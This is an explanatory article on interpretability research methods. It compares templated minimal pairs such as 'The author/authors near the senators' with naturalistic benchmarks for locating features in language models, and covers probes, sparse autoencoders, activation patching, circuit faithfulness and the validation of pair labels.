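# Templated minimal pairs and naturalistic benchmarks for locating features in language models

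## What a feature is, and how constructed and natural text are used to find one

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It computes these probabilities through billions of arithmetic operations that no programmer wrote by hand, and interpretability is the study of what those operations do. Much of this research tries to find where in the model particular information is located, such as the information that a noun is plural or that a statement is false. Researchers use two kinds of text for this. Templated minimal pairs are made by a program that fills the slots of a fixed sentence frame from word lists, producing two sentences that differ in one property and otherwise match. Naturalistic benchmarks are test sets of text that people wrote or collected for ordinary use or for a realistic task, such as school science questions. Researchers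 commonly use pairs to look for the property in the model, then test what they found on a benchmark.

Grammatical number is an easy property to follow through the whole procedure. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a set of tasks for testing interpretability methods, pairs "The author near the senators", which takes "is", with "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". The noun nearest the verb is plural in both, so a model that matched the verb to the last noun would get the singular sentence wrong. To get both right, the model has to carry the subject's number across the three words before the verb.

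### Activations, directions and latents

A model first turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds the results of its own computation to them. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. By the middle of the stack, the activation at "senators" can also contain information about "author", because attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, may have copied it there. Arora and colleagues note that for the subject's grammatical number to affect the verb, some position has to carry it at every layer, because there is no other route to the output. It is less obvious which of the numbers in a vector hold this information.

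Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, report that individual entries of a model's activation vectors often respond to several unrelated things, so a single entry is often not enough to identify a property. Researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products gives a score. If the score is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones, whatever the sentence is about, the direction is a candidate for where the model represents grammatical number. The idea that models represent properties along straight directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues consider a useful approximation with known exceptions.

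The crudest way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation over many sentences with singular subjects from the average over many with plural subjects. This works rather well. A linear probe takes a little more work. It is a classifier that learns weights and a cut-off from activations labelled "singular" or "plural", and the researcher then checks it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activation is enough to recover the number, but not that the model itself recovers it this way. A probe can also score well by exploiting accidents of the data, so Barez and colleagues want its accuracy compared with that of a probe trained on random labels. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

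Both of these methods require someone to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a neural network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the sum as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, each v is a fixed direction of length one, and b is a constant. The coefficients f are never negative, and for any word nearly all of them are zero. The last term, ε, is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and its coefficient is how active it is. An SAE is trained without labels for plurals, so it may not have a latent for them, and finding one requires looking at the text on which each latent is active. For Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, Marks and colleagues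 trained dictionaries with 64 latents for every entry of the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024, they found latents that track the number of the noun at the head of a phrase and stay active until the phrase ends. In "The authors near the senators", such a latent would still be active at "senators", where the model has to predict the verb.

Dictionaries vary from one training run to the next, so a published dictionary is only one possible way to decompose the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 by how much worse the model predicted text without them, and 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. They traced this to a few unusually large activations, and in the affected models they largely fixed it by removing the dominant direction before training.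 Even then, only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred.

Researchers use the word feature for something inside the model, usually a direction or a latent, that they take to represent a property of the text. Barez and colleagues use the word only if the feature's activity predicts the property and changing that activity changes what the model does. Averages, probes and dictionaries provide evidence only about the first condition. Testing the second requires intervening on the model while it runs.

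### Ablation, steering and patching

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, made to see how the output responds.

Ablation removes information from a model, for example by setting a latent to zero or to its average over many texts, or by subtracting from an activation the part that lies along a direction. If ablating the number direction at "senators" makes the model equally likely to write "is" and "are" after "The author near the senators", then the direction contributed to agreement. Erasing a whole activation is less informative, because an activation holds many kinds of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". The activations there encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a place and that the landmark is the Colosseum, so erasing them affects the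 model if any of these matters.

In steering, the researcher multiplies a direction by a chosen strength and adds it to the activation. If adding the plural direction while the model reads the singular sentence raises the probability of "are", that is evidence that the direction influences the verb. However, Barez and colleagues warn that steering can work through unintended pathways, and that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another.

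Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another sentence, rather than with an invented value. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The author near the senators" and the researcher records the probabilities of "is" and "are". In the contrasting run, the model processes "The authors near the senators" and the researcher saves the activations. In the patched run, the model processes the singular sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If probability shifts from "is" towards "are", the activation there encoded whether the subject was singular or plural. Repeating the patched run for every layer and position maps where the model encodes this information. Marks and colleagues measure the effect as the change in log P("are") − log P("is") from the clean run to the patched run.

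Patching can also swap a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Write a for a direction of length one and h for the activation at the chosen spot. Arora and colleagues then compute

new h = h(singular) + [a·h(plural) − a·h(singular)] a

where the dot stands for the weighted sum described earlier. If the singular sentence scores −2 along the direction and the plural one scores 3, the new activation scores 3 and is otherwise the same as before. A researcher can put the direction from a probe, or any other candidate, to a causal test in this way.

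The direction of copying matters because overwriting parts of a good run shows which parts the behaviour depends on, while restoring parts of a bad run shows which are enough to bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that feed a third. If the third needs both, damaging either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one repairs nothing. If the third needs only one of them, as happens in real models, damaging either one alone has no visible effect, and a researcher who tried nothing else would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

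### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. Faithfulness is the measure of how much it reproduces, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define it with the same kind of singular and plural pair. Take as the score the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs. Let S be the full model's score on the singular sentence and P its score on the plural one. Now run the singular sentence again, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its values for the plural sentence, and call the resulting score C. Then

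faithfulness = (C − P) / (S − P)

As a hypothetical example, if S is 0.6 and P is −0.5, whether the subject is singular or plural changes the full model's score by 1.1. A circuit that brings the score up to 0.38 accounts for 0.88 of that difference, so its faithfulness is 0.8. The ideal value is 1, but the ratio is only loosely a share because it can fall below 0 or exceed 1. When the full model hardly distinguishes the two sentences, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be absurd. Wu and colleagues found that this is often the cause of extremely poor scores on single sentences, rather than a serious fault in the circuit.

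Some studies freeze everything outside the circuit at average values instead, so two faithfulness figures may not be comparable. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement. They needed about 100 nodes (latents, plus the SAE's error terms) to account for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits of single neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half. The comparison favours the latents, as they acknowledge, because each error term counts as one node but is a whole vector. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early layers deal with particular words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

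### Search with pairs, test on a benchmark

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, applied the two-stage procedure to a property of more practical interest than plurals. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and tend to score an answer higher in Markdown (markup for headings, bold type and the like) than in plain text. To locate this preference, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with the markup and one without, and selected ten latents that were reliably more active on the formatted version. They then set those ten to zero while running six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of better and worse answers in varying styles. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the benchmark's hard questions, where many reward models judge by style and score near chance, and overall performance held steady.

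Their pairs came from a language model rather than a template, but the search follows the same logic. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) calls this the contrastive method, which compares each latent's average activation between two groups of examples and keeps the latents with the largest differences.

The main reason to look for latents on constructed pairs, and not on the benchmark, is control. Benchmark texts differ in many ways at once, so a latent that is more active on formatted answers there might be responding to length or topic. The two texts in a good pair differ in little besides the property being studied. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), a study of SAE latents on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, relies on the principle that when two sentences differ minimally, a difference in the model's preference reflects the grammatical rule and not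 the surface form.

Templates also put corresponding words in the same positions. In every sentence from the "author near the senators" frame, the subject is the second word and the verb comes after the fifth, so researchers can average a latent's effect at the second word over thousands of sentences. Marks and colleagues do this for templated text. For other text, they have to add up each latent's effects over all positions before averaging, which loses the information about where each effect occurred.

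Templates also make it easy to produce many examples. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, generated 40,000 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", along with about 75,000 arithmetic questions. It also uses the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of about 7,500 school science questions that people had to write individually. *SLAM* (2026) starts from templates and produces about 88,000 pairs covering 104 linguistic phenomena.

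Sentence frames lack the variety of ordinary text. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is evidence only about the prompts used to obtain it, so they recommend using narrow variations to explore and a wide range of prompts to confirm. A latent that controls the verb in one frame may have no effect when the subject is a pronoun or when a long clause separates the subject from the verb, and ordinary text is full of such cases. Benchmarks also test tasks people care about, unlike choosing a verb in a sentence about authors near senators. If an ablation stops a reward model from overrating Markdown on RM-Bench, the improvement is useful in practice, and the rest of the benchmark shows whether the ablation damaged anything else.

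### Internal and external validity

Psychologists and social scientists have long faced this trade-off between control and realism, and their terms for it apply here. Internal validity is how well a study shows that the intended property, and nothing else, produced the result. External validity is how far the result holds for texts unlike those in the study.

Pairs have internal validity only if they vary the intended property alone. Suppose the two texts were "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senator". Both are good English, but both nouns change number, so a latent that follows the number of the last noun separates the texts as well as one that follows the number of the subject. Arora and colleagues rule this out by keeping "senators" in both. Patching also depends on the contrast, because it locates only what handles the differences between the two texts. If the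 Colosseum is replaced with the Louvre, patching locates what handles the landmark, and if the English sentence is replaced with its Italian translation, it locates what handles the language. Mueller and colleagues say that the contrasting input largely defines the task.

A benchmark written by people can also lack external validity. School science questions with four options each are one kind of text, so an ablation that works on them may not work on conversations.

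### Kind of text and kind of evidence

Whether the text is templated or natural is a separate question from whether the researcher observes the model's activations or intervenes on them. The two are easy to confuse because researchers so often search for a feature with pairs and test it on a benchmark. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which ranks knowledge of correlations below knowledge of what an intervention would change, to look for interpretability claims that go beyond their evidence. The kind of text does not determine where a method falls in this hierarchy, since training a probe on a million newspaper sentences is still observation, while patching a single templated pair is an intervention.

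Researchers use both constructed and natural text to observe activations and to intervene on them. Arora and colleagues train probes on templated sentences, then patch along the resulting directions on more templated sentences. Searching for SAE latents on natural text is common practice. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe practitioners who rank latents by how their activations vary with a behaviour across natural prompts, and only then steer or ablate the ones they picked. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by ablating them on Wikipedia text, so their search was itself an intervention. Mueller and colleagues run the same kind of patching test on generated sentences about Mary and John and on the ARC questions, which no one had studied causally before.

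## Building minimal pairs from templates

The "author near the senators" frame comes from a hand-written grammar test in SyntaxGym, a 2020 collection of test suites. A language model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version than to the ungrammatical one. Arora and colleagues turned these suites into the templates of *CausalGym*, and doing so required most of the decisions that go into building minimal pairs.

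### From a test suite to a template

The builder first needs a property that has two values and changes which word should come next. Grammatical number is one such property, and *CausalGym* has 28 tasks besides the one about authors and senators. In one, "John walked because" should continue with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she". In another, "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown" can continue with "any", but replacing "No" with "The" requires "some" instead.

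SyntaxGym divides its sentences into regions, such as the subject, the preposition and the verb, which come in the same order throughout a suite. Each agreement item has four sentences. Two are correct, "The author near the senators is good" and "The authors near the senator are good", and the other two have the wrong verb. SyntaxGym includes the wrong versions to test whether the model assigns them a lower probability. Arora and colleagues instead studied how a model turns a difference in its input into a difference in its output, which requires two grammatical sentences that take different verbs. They therefore dropped the wrong versions, cut the sentences off before the verb, and made the verb the answer the model has to predict. They also gave both sentences the same second noun, so that only the subject changes.

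The suites were also too small. Each had fewer than 50 items, and a method that learns a direction from examples needs more than that, plus separate sentences to test it on. Because all the items in a suite have the same regions in the same order, a program can make new items by swapping parts between them. For example, it can combine "The author near the senators" and "The guard behind the managers" to make "The author behind the managers". Arora and colleagues removed by hand any options that would have produced doubtful grammar. They discarded two of SyntaxGym's 33 suites because those two could not yield pairs of grammatical sentences, merged six others into three, and added a new task on gender, for a total of 29 tasks.

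### Filling the slots

A small template shows how quickly the pairs multiply. Take the frame "The [subject] [preposition] the [noun]" with these word lists:

| Slot | Options |
|---|---|
| Subject | author/authors, guard/guards, pilot/pilots, farmer/farmers |
| Preposition | near, behind, beside |
| Noun | senators, managers, doctors, actors, lawyers |

To make a pair, the program picks a subject and puts its singular form in one sentence and its plural in the other. It then picks a preposition and a noun to use in both sentences. With 4 subjects, 3 prepositions and 5 nouns, the program can make 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 pairs from only 12 entries. Doubling every list gives 8 × 6 × 10 = 480.

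The 60 pairs contain only four subjects, so they are much weaker evidence about nouns in general than 60 pairs with 60 different subjects would be. Test sets that reuse the training vocabulary have the same limitation. Arora and colleagues kept training sentences out of their test set, but they built both sets from the same word lists.

Larger projects replace the short lists with a shared vocabulary and rules for choosing words from it. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 118 templates for Chinese built this way. A slot can contain a fixed word, any word with certain properties, a word that agrees or disagrees with another slot, or a phrase defined in advance. In the pair "Mr Wang likes himself" and "Mr Wang likes herself", the pronoun matches the gender of "Mr Wang" only in the first sentence. A template can produce this pair only if someone has recorded that gender. Eight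 linguists spent about two months on the templates and the vocabulary.

### Lining up positions and balancing answers

Patching works only if each token position holds the same slot in both sentences. Two sentences with the same number of words can still be misaligned. Suppose a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, leaves "pilot" whole but splits "pilots" in two. Every later word in the plural sentence then shifts one position later. Patching the fifth position of "The pilot near the senators" would overwrite the activation at "senators" with the activation at "the" from the plural sentence.

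The usual remedy is to tokenize both versions and drop the pair if the token counts differ. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, has an alignment guard that rejects prompt variants if their length differs from the original's. The counts should match slot by slot, since two differences within a sentence can cancel out. Researchers have to repeat the check for every model with a different tokenizer, and it tends to remove rarer words, which tokenizers split more often.

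Some contrasts cannot be made with sentences of equal length. One *CausalGym* task compares "While the lawyers lost the plans", which needs a main clause, with "The lawyers lost the plans", which can end there. Arora and colleagues therefore align sentences by region and intervene at the last token of each region.

The answers also need balancing. If 70% of the sentences had singular subjects, a probe that always predicted "singular" would be right 70% of the time. Arora and colleagues generate 200 pairs for training, then add a copy of each pair with its sentences swapped. The resulting 400 examples contain each answer equally often, and every intervention runs both from singular to plural and from plural to singular.

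### Keeping the items the model gets right

Many researchers then run the model on the finished pairs and keep only those where it gives the correct verb the higher probability in both sentences. They reason that a mechanism can be located only where it is working. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a common workflow for finding circuits that starts from a behaviour the model performs well, so that the mechanism is reliably present. Filtering applies the same principle to individual pairs. It also removes many of the pairs that the model hardly distinguishes, which Wu and colleagues found were responsible for the most extreme faithfulness scores.

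However, the filter narrows the study from all sentences of this kind to those where the model handles number correctly. Suppose a model has one mechanism that follows the subject and another that follows the nearest noun, and it makes a mistake whenever the second outweighs the first. The filter removes the sentences where this happens, so the second mechanism will look less important than it is. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports a similar problem in real language models, attributing their errors with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. A researcher who looked only at correct answers could easily miss this.

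The filter also keeps different sentences for different models. Average accuracy on the *CausalGym* tasks rises from 62% for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to 89% for one with 6.9 billion. If each model were tested only on the sentences it gets right, any comparison between models would mix the effect of size with the effect of the sentences. Passing the filter also doesn't prove that a model has the mechanism, because a model that picks between two answers at random gets both sentences of a pair right a quarter of the time.

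Arora and colleagues kept the tasks that models did badly on. They reported accuracy next to the results for each task and greyed out the rows below 60%. This seems better than dropping those tasks, or at least a useful addition to a filtered result, because readers can see how much of the material the model could handle.

### Pairs with an unacceptable sentence

The best-known collection of templated pairs, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is a benchmark of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, called paradigms, which cover 12 areas of grammar. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The words come from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries.

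This design makes the pairs easy to score. The tester adds up the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the words of each sentence and gives the model credit if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. The model needs no extra training or instructions. A single sentence's probability is a poor measure of acceptability because it also depends on length and word frequency, but the two sentences of a pair nearly match in both.

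Such a pair is awkward to use for patching. The two sentences about cats are identical up to the verb, and a language model of this kind computes each activation only from the words so far, so the activations at "cats" are identical too. Swapping them would change nothing, even though this is where the model would represent the subject's number. The activations differ from the verb onwards, but no obvious next word is right after one sentence and wrong after the other, so it is unclear what output to measure. Arora and colleagues did not use *BLiMP*, although it has many more examples, because they needed two grammatical sentences that differ in a specific property.

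Anyone who used *BLiMP* pairs to look for number would, to a large extent, find a general signal of grammaticality instead. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) subtracted the average activation over unacceptable sentences from the average over acceptable ones in 25 models. A direction from one *BLiMP* paradigm often separated the sentences of paradigms about quite different rules. When they left out tests on the same area of grammar, the share of successful tests at the end of the sentence fell by only about 2 percentage points. They found no signal just before the critical word, the one that makes a sentence ungrammatical. The directions were more accurate within their own area of grammar, by 14 percentage points at the critical word and 6.6 at the end of the sentence, so they also contain some information about the particular rule.

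Minimal pairs can be used to study a model's internals as well as to score it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used *BLiMP* to study seven models and found that different kinds of agreement involve the same units inside them.

### Checking the labels with people

A template labels its sentences automatically, and speakers may disagree with the label. Warstadt and colleagues showed five pairs from each paradigm to 20 people and asked them to choose the acceptable sentence. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual answers agreed 88.6% of the time. They required the majority to agree with the label on at least four of a paradigm's five pairs, and two paradigms failed. Liu and colleagues also sampled five pairs per template, collected 25 answers for each, and found 94.6% agreement. These checks test the templates more than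 the individual pairs, since five pairs are half a percent of a *BLiMP* paradigm.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reexamined individual answers for 348 *BLiMP* pairs, with about 20 raters each, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, with 12 native speakers each. In 19 of the English pairs (5.5%) and 112 of the French pairs (6.6%), no more than half of the judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable. For example, raters split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". Such a pair is not necessarily a mistake, because dialects vary and acceptability is a matter of degree, but it is hard to know what a feature that separates those two sentences represents.

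### Letting language models check the labels

Checking pairs with human judges takes time and money. Tang and Qu tried using the large language models (LLMs) Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna instead. Each model chose the better sentence in every pair and, in a separate test, rated each sentence on its own from 1 to 5. This gave six checkers, and a majority vote of the three models' choices gave a seventh.

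When choosing between sentences, the individual models matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of the English pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. Both results are possible because a checker that approved every label would match people on about 94% of the pairs and catch no bad ones. Rating the sentences separately caught more of the bad pairs, 38% to 52%, but also flagged many good ones. With only 19 bad pairs in English, these percentages are rough, and the planned test of whether the best checker was worse than three people was inconclusive. In French, the models caught 38% to 46% of the bad pairs when choosing between sentences, and one person caught 50%.

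More seriously, the good pairs that the checkers flagged were harder for language models than the ones they accepted. Tang and Qu tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that the main checker, Gemini with separate ratings, flagged than on pairs it accepted. Flagged pairs were harder in all 70 combinations of checker and tested model. Deleting everything the main checker flagged raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

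Any judge's objection seems to pick out difficult sentences to some extent, since pairs that a single person flagged were 13.7 points harder. But the gap was larger for all seven checkers. One French pair tests the choice between "matériaux" and "médiums" as a word for a painter's oil, acrylic and watercolour. Eleven of the 12 speakers chose "matériaux", the intended answer. All seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right.

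A plausible reason is that the checkers and the tested models were trained on similar text and rate the same sentences as odd, though Tang and Qu did not test this directly. If so, vetting by a model has an unintended effect similar to that of the success filter described above. It removes sentences that people accept and models get wrong, and it leaves in some that people reject.

The size of the effect varies. On the French set, every tested model scored higher after Gemini filtered the pairs than after people did, by 3.4 points on average. On the English set, where Gemini removed only 31 pairs, the average score was the same under both filters. A replication on Dutch pairs, with the whole procedure fixed beforehand, found that flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder. No filter changed the ranking of the tested models much, so the harm is to absolute scores and to the record of what models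 get wrong. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

### Implausible content

Templates also produce sentences that hardly anyone would write, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", an example from Warstadt and colleagues. They argued that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) objected in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast. They cited evidence that implausibility can affect people's judgments even when they are choosing between two sentences.

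Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, later gave the original defence a mathematical form. In their model, a writer has a message m in mind, with probability P(m), and makes a grammatical error with some small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, and no other message is likely to have produced the same words, their assumptions imply roughly

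P(acceptable sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(unacceptable sentence) = P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

The first is K/ε times the second, however improbable the message is. Sam's glaciers cancel out.

Comparing two sentences' probabilities controls for how likely the message is only if both sentences express the same message. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. Hu and colleagues used about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs, including *BLiMP* and SyntaxGym, to test the theory that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammaticality. As the theory predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning.

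That supports using implausible pairs for scoring, but a search for features relies on activations. Li and Kim took directions for grammaticality from plausible sentences and applied them to implausible ones. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on average and by 4.3 points in the worst-affected model, so implausible content seems to be a minor problem, at least for grammaticality.

### Sentences that are too much alike

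Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also objected that the sentences from a template all have essentially the same structure. For each paradigm, they wrote a simple rule that ignores grammatical structure, such as making the verb agree with the first noun. The rules averaged 84% on BLiMP and 94% on Zorro, a similar set with a smaller vocabulary for models trained on speech to children. For one Zorro paradigm, the rule only has to choose the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the".

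The objection applies to feature searches too. In all of *CausalGym*'s subject-verb tasks, the subject is also the first noun, so a feature for the number of the first noun would perform as well as one for the number of the subject. Testing other frames is the only way to tell how much a result depends on the chosen one.

As an alternative to templated sentences, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommended LI-Adger, a set of plausible hand-written sentences based on examples from a linguistics journal and a textbook. Li and Kim derived directions from LI-Adger and tested them on *BLiMP*, so shared templates could not help. The directions worked on 94% of the paradigms in Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and on 13% in Pythia-14M, the smallest model. The grammaticality signal in the larger models is therefore not just a by-product of *BLiMP*'s templates.

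### Text the model would not produce

When a chatbot writes an answer, it continues its own text, which may look nothing like the sentences in a test. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* that this difference can make test results misleading. They tested systems that translate English into German, using pairs built around two errors that such systems hardly ever make: replacing a noun with "Ding", the German for "thing", and using the genitive case after prepositions that take the dative. On a good test, the systems should practically always score the correct version higher.

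On pairs made from human translations, a small system trained on a larger one's output preferred the correct version in 94.7% of the "Ding" pairs and 91.2% of the genitive pairs. Taken at face value, these scores would imply errors that almost never appear in the system's actual translations. On pairs made from machine translations, the scores rose to 98.7% and 99.6%. Vamvas and Sennrich also measured how far each test was from what the system would write, using the difference in average log-probability per token between the system's own translation and the sentence it preferred in the pair. For the "Ding" pairs, this difference was 2.5 with human translations and 0.7 with machine translations.

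Translation systems do leave out clauses, and for this fault machine-made pairs raised the larger system's score only from 75.5% to 87.7%. Using machine-made pairs thus removed most of the false alarms without hiding the real problem.

The human translations that Vamvas and Sennrich studied were ordinary prose. They did not test templated sentences, which may be even further from what a model would write. A feature that separates templated pairs could be one that the model seldom uses in its own text. Vamvas and Sennrich advise making pairs from machine-generated text when the aim is to predict what a system will write, although this gives less control. They would keep human-made pairs for testing how the system handles improbable input.

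## Ranking candidate features on paired sentences

The difference in means is the direction from one group's average activation to the other's. With paired sentences, researchers can compute it by subtracting the activations at matching positions in each pair and averaging the differences. The same calculation on SAE coefficients gives one average difference per latent. A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so the results depend heavily on how the researcher sorts them.

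### What the subtraction removes

Suppose the activation just before the verb is a sum of four contributions: p for the subject's grammatical number, f for the sentence frame, w for the words in the other slots and the subject noun's meaning, and e for everything else. For the two sentences of a pair,

h(plural) = p(plural) + f + w + e₁

h(singular) = p(singular) + f + w + e₂

The sentences share f and w, so subtracting leaves

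h(plural) − h(singular) = [p(plural) − p(singular)] + [e₁ − e₂]

In an invented example, a plural subject adds 1 to one entry of the activation, the frame adds 4, and the words in "The authors near the senators" add 2.5, for a total of 7.5. The singular version totals 6.5, so subtracting it leaves 1, which is exactly the effect of number. Subtracting the total for "The guard behind the managers", where the words contribute −1 and the total is 3, would instead leave 4.5, of which 3.5 comes from the difference in words.

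Real activations are not such simple sums. A model may represent "authors" and "guards" as plural in slightly different ways, so the difference varies from pair to pair. The cancellation is also less exact for latents, because their coefficients can't go below zero. If the frame keeps a latent inactive in both sentences, the latent's difference is zero, even if it responds strongly to plurals elsewhere.

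Averaging over many unmatched sentences would also get rid of the words' influence eventually. Pairing does it with fewer sentences. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of a latent's coefficient over the plural and singular sentences, and let r be the correlation between the two coefficients in a pair. With n independent pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂) / n

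With s₁ = s₂ = 1, n = 100 and no correlation, the variance is 2/100 = 0.02. If the shared words caused nine tenths of the variation, the sum above would give r = 0.9, and the variance would fall to (2 − 1.8)/100 = 0.002. Unmatched sentences would need n = 1,000 to reach the same variance. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, falls from 0.14 to 0.045, so a true difference of 0.2 that was hard to tell from chance becomes easy to detect.

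Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that shuffling the pairs of singular and plural sentences does not change the average difference vector. Precision improves because both groups are built from the same words. The researcher needs to know the original pairing only to estimate the error correctly and to see whether the pairs agree.

### What survives the subtraction and what never enters it

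If some other property q always changes along with grammatical number, each difference also contains q(plural) − q(singular), and so does the average. In the small template above, every plural subject ends in "s", so a latent that responds to a final "s" would do as well at the subject as one that responds to plurals. Adding pairs makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the contribution from q. The formula describes only random error, so a small variance doesn't rule out a confound, and confounds are common in real data.

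The frame causes the opposite problem. Because f is the same in every sentence, it cancels, and the data cannot show what would happen with a different f. Adding more pairs like "The authors near the senators" would not show whether the same latent responds to a subject that follows its verb.

The choice of contrast therefore partly determines which feature ranks highest. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of searching for a feature for politicians. If the contrasting examples are names of other people, the search can't distinguish that feature from one for political content in general. Using random words instead makes it hard to rule out a feature for people in general, since few random words refer to people.

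### Size, consistency and classifier weights

The simplest rule ranks latents by the size of their average difference. Another ranks them by consistency, such as the share of pairs in which the latent is more active in the plural sentence. The two rules can produce very different rankings. In the invented example below, each cell gives a latent's coefficient in the singular sentence, then in the plural one.

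| Subject | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| author/authors | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1.0 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| guard/guards | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1.2 | 8.3 → 7.9 |
| pilot/pilots | 0 → 10 | 0 → 0.9 | 7.8 → 8.4 |
| farmer/farmers | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1.1 | 8.2 → 7.7 |
| doctor/doctors | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.8 | 7.9 → 8.2 |
| Average difference | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Pairs with a higher plural value | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

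Latent C is very active in every sentence, probably because of something in the frame, and the subtraction removes almost all of that activity. Ranking by average difference puts A first, although A responds to only one of the five plurals and may simply represent the word "pilots". B ranks first by consistency, and also when each average is divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives about 6.3 for B, 0.4 for A and 0.2 for C.

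Ranking by consistency alone would tie B with a latent that rose by only 0.001 in every pair, a change that may be too small to affect anything later in the model. It makes sense to require a change that is both reasonably large and consistent across pairs. The search for Markdown latents in *SteerRM* also looked for latents that were reliably more active.

A third way to rank candidates is by their weights in a classifier. The researcher trains a linear probe to tell plural from singular sentences, usually with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and sorts the candidates by the absolute size of their weights. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar for individual neurons in Pythia models. They kept the neurons with the largest differences in means, then trained probes that could use only a few of them. Unlike the other rules, a classifier fits the weights of all the candidates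 together, so if two latents carry the same information, one of them may get a weight near zero. A low rank is therefore poor evidence that a latent is unrelated to the property.

The errors of a single-neuron probe also help show what the neuron represents. Gurnee and colleagues note that if the neuron responds to nearly all French text but also to much else, it may represent something broader than French, or several unrelated things. If it responds only to French text but fails to respond to much of it, it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns.

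With full activation vectors, a classifier can separate the groups too easily. Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier on 500 positive and 500 negative activations, each with 4,096 entries. Both found directions along which the groups hardly overlapped, even for behaviours where the groups overlapped heavily along the difference in means. However, he measured this on the training activations, and when activations have more entries than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even when the labels are random. The difference in means is cruder, but it is much less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

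### LinguaLens: scoring latents on pairs, then intervening

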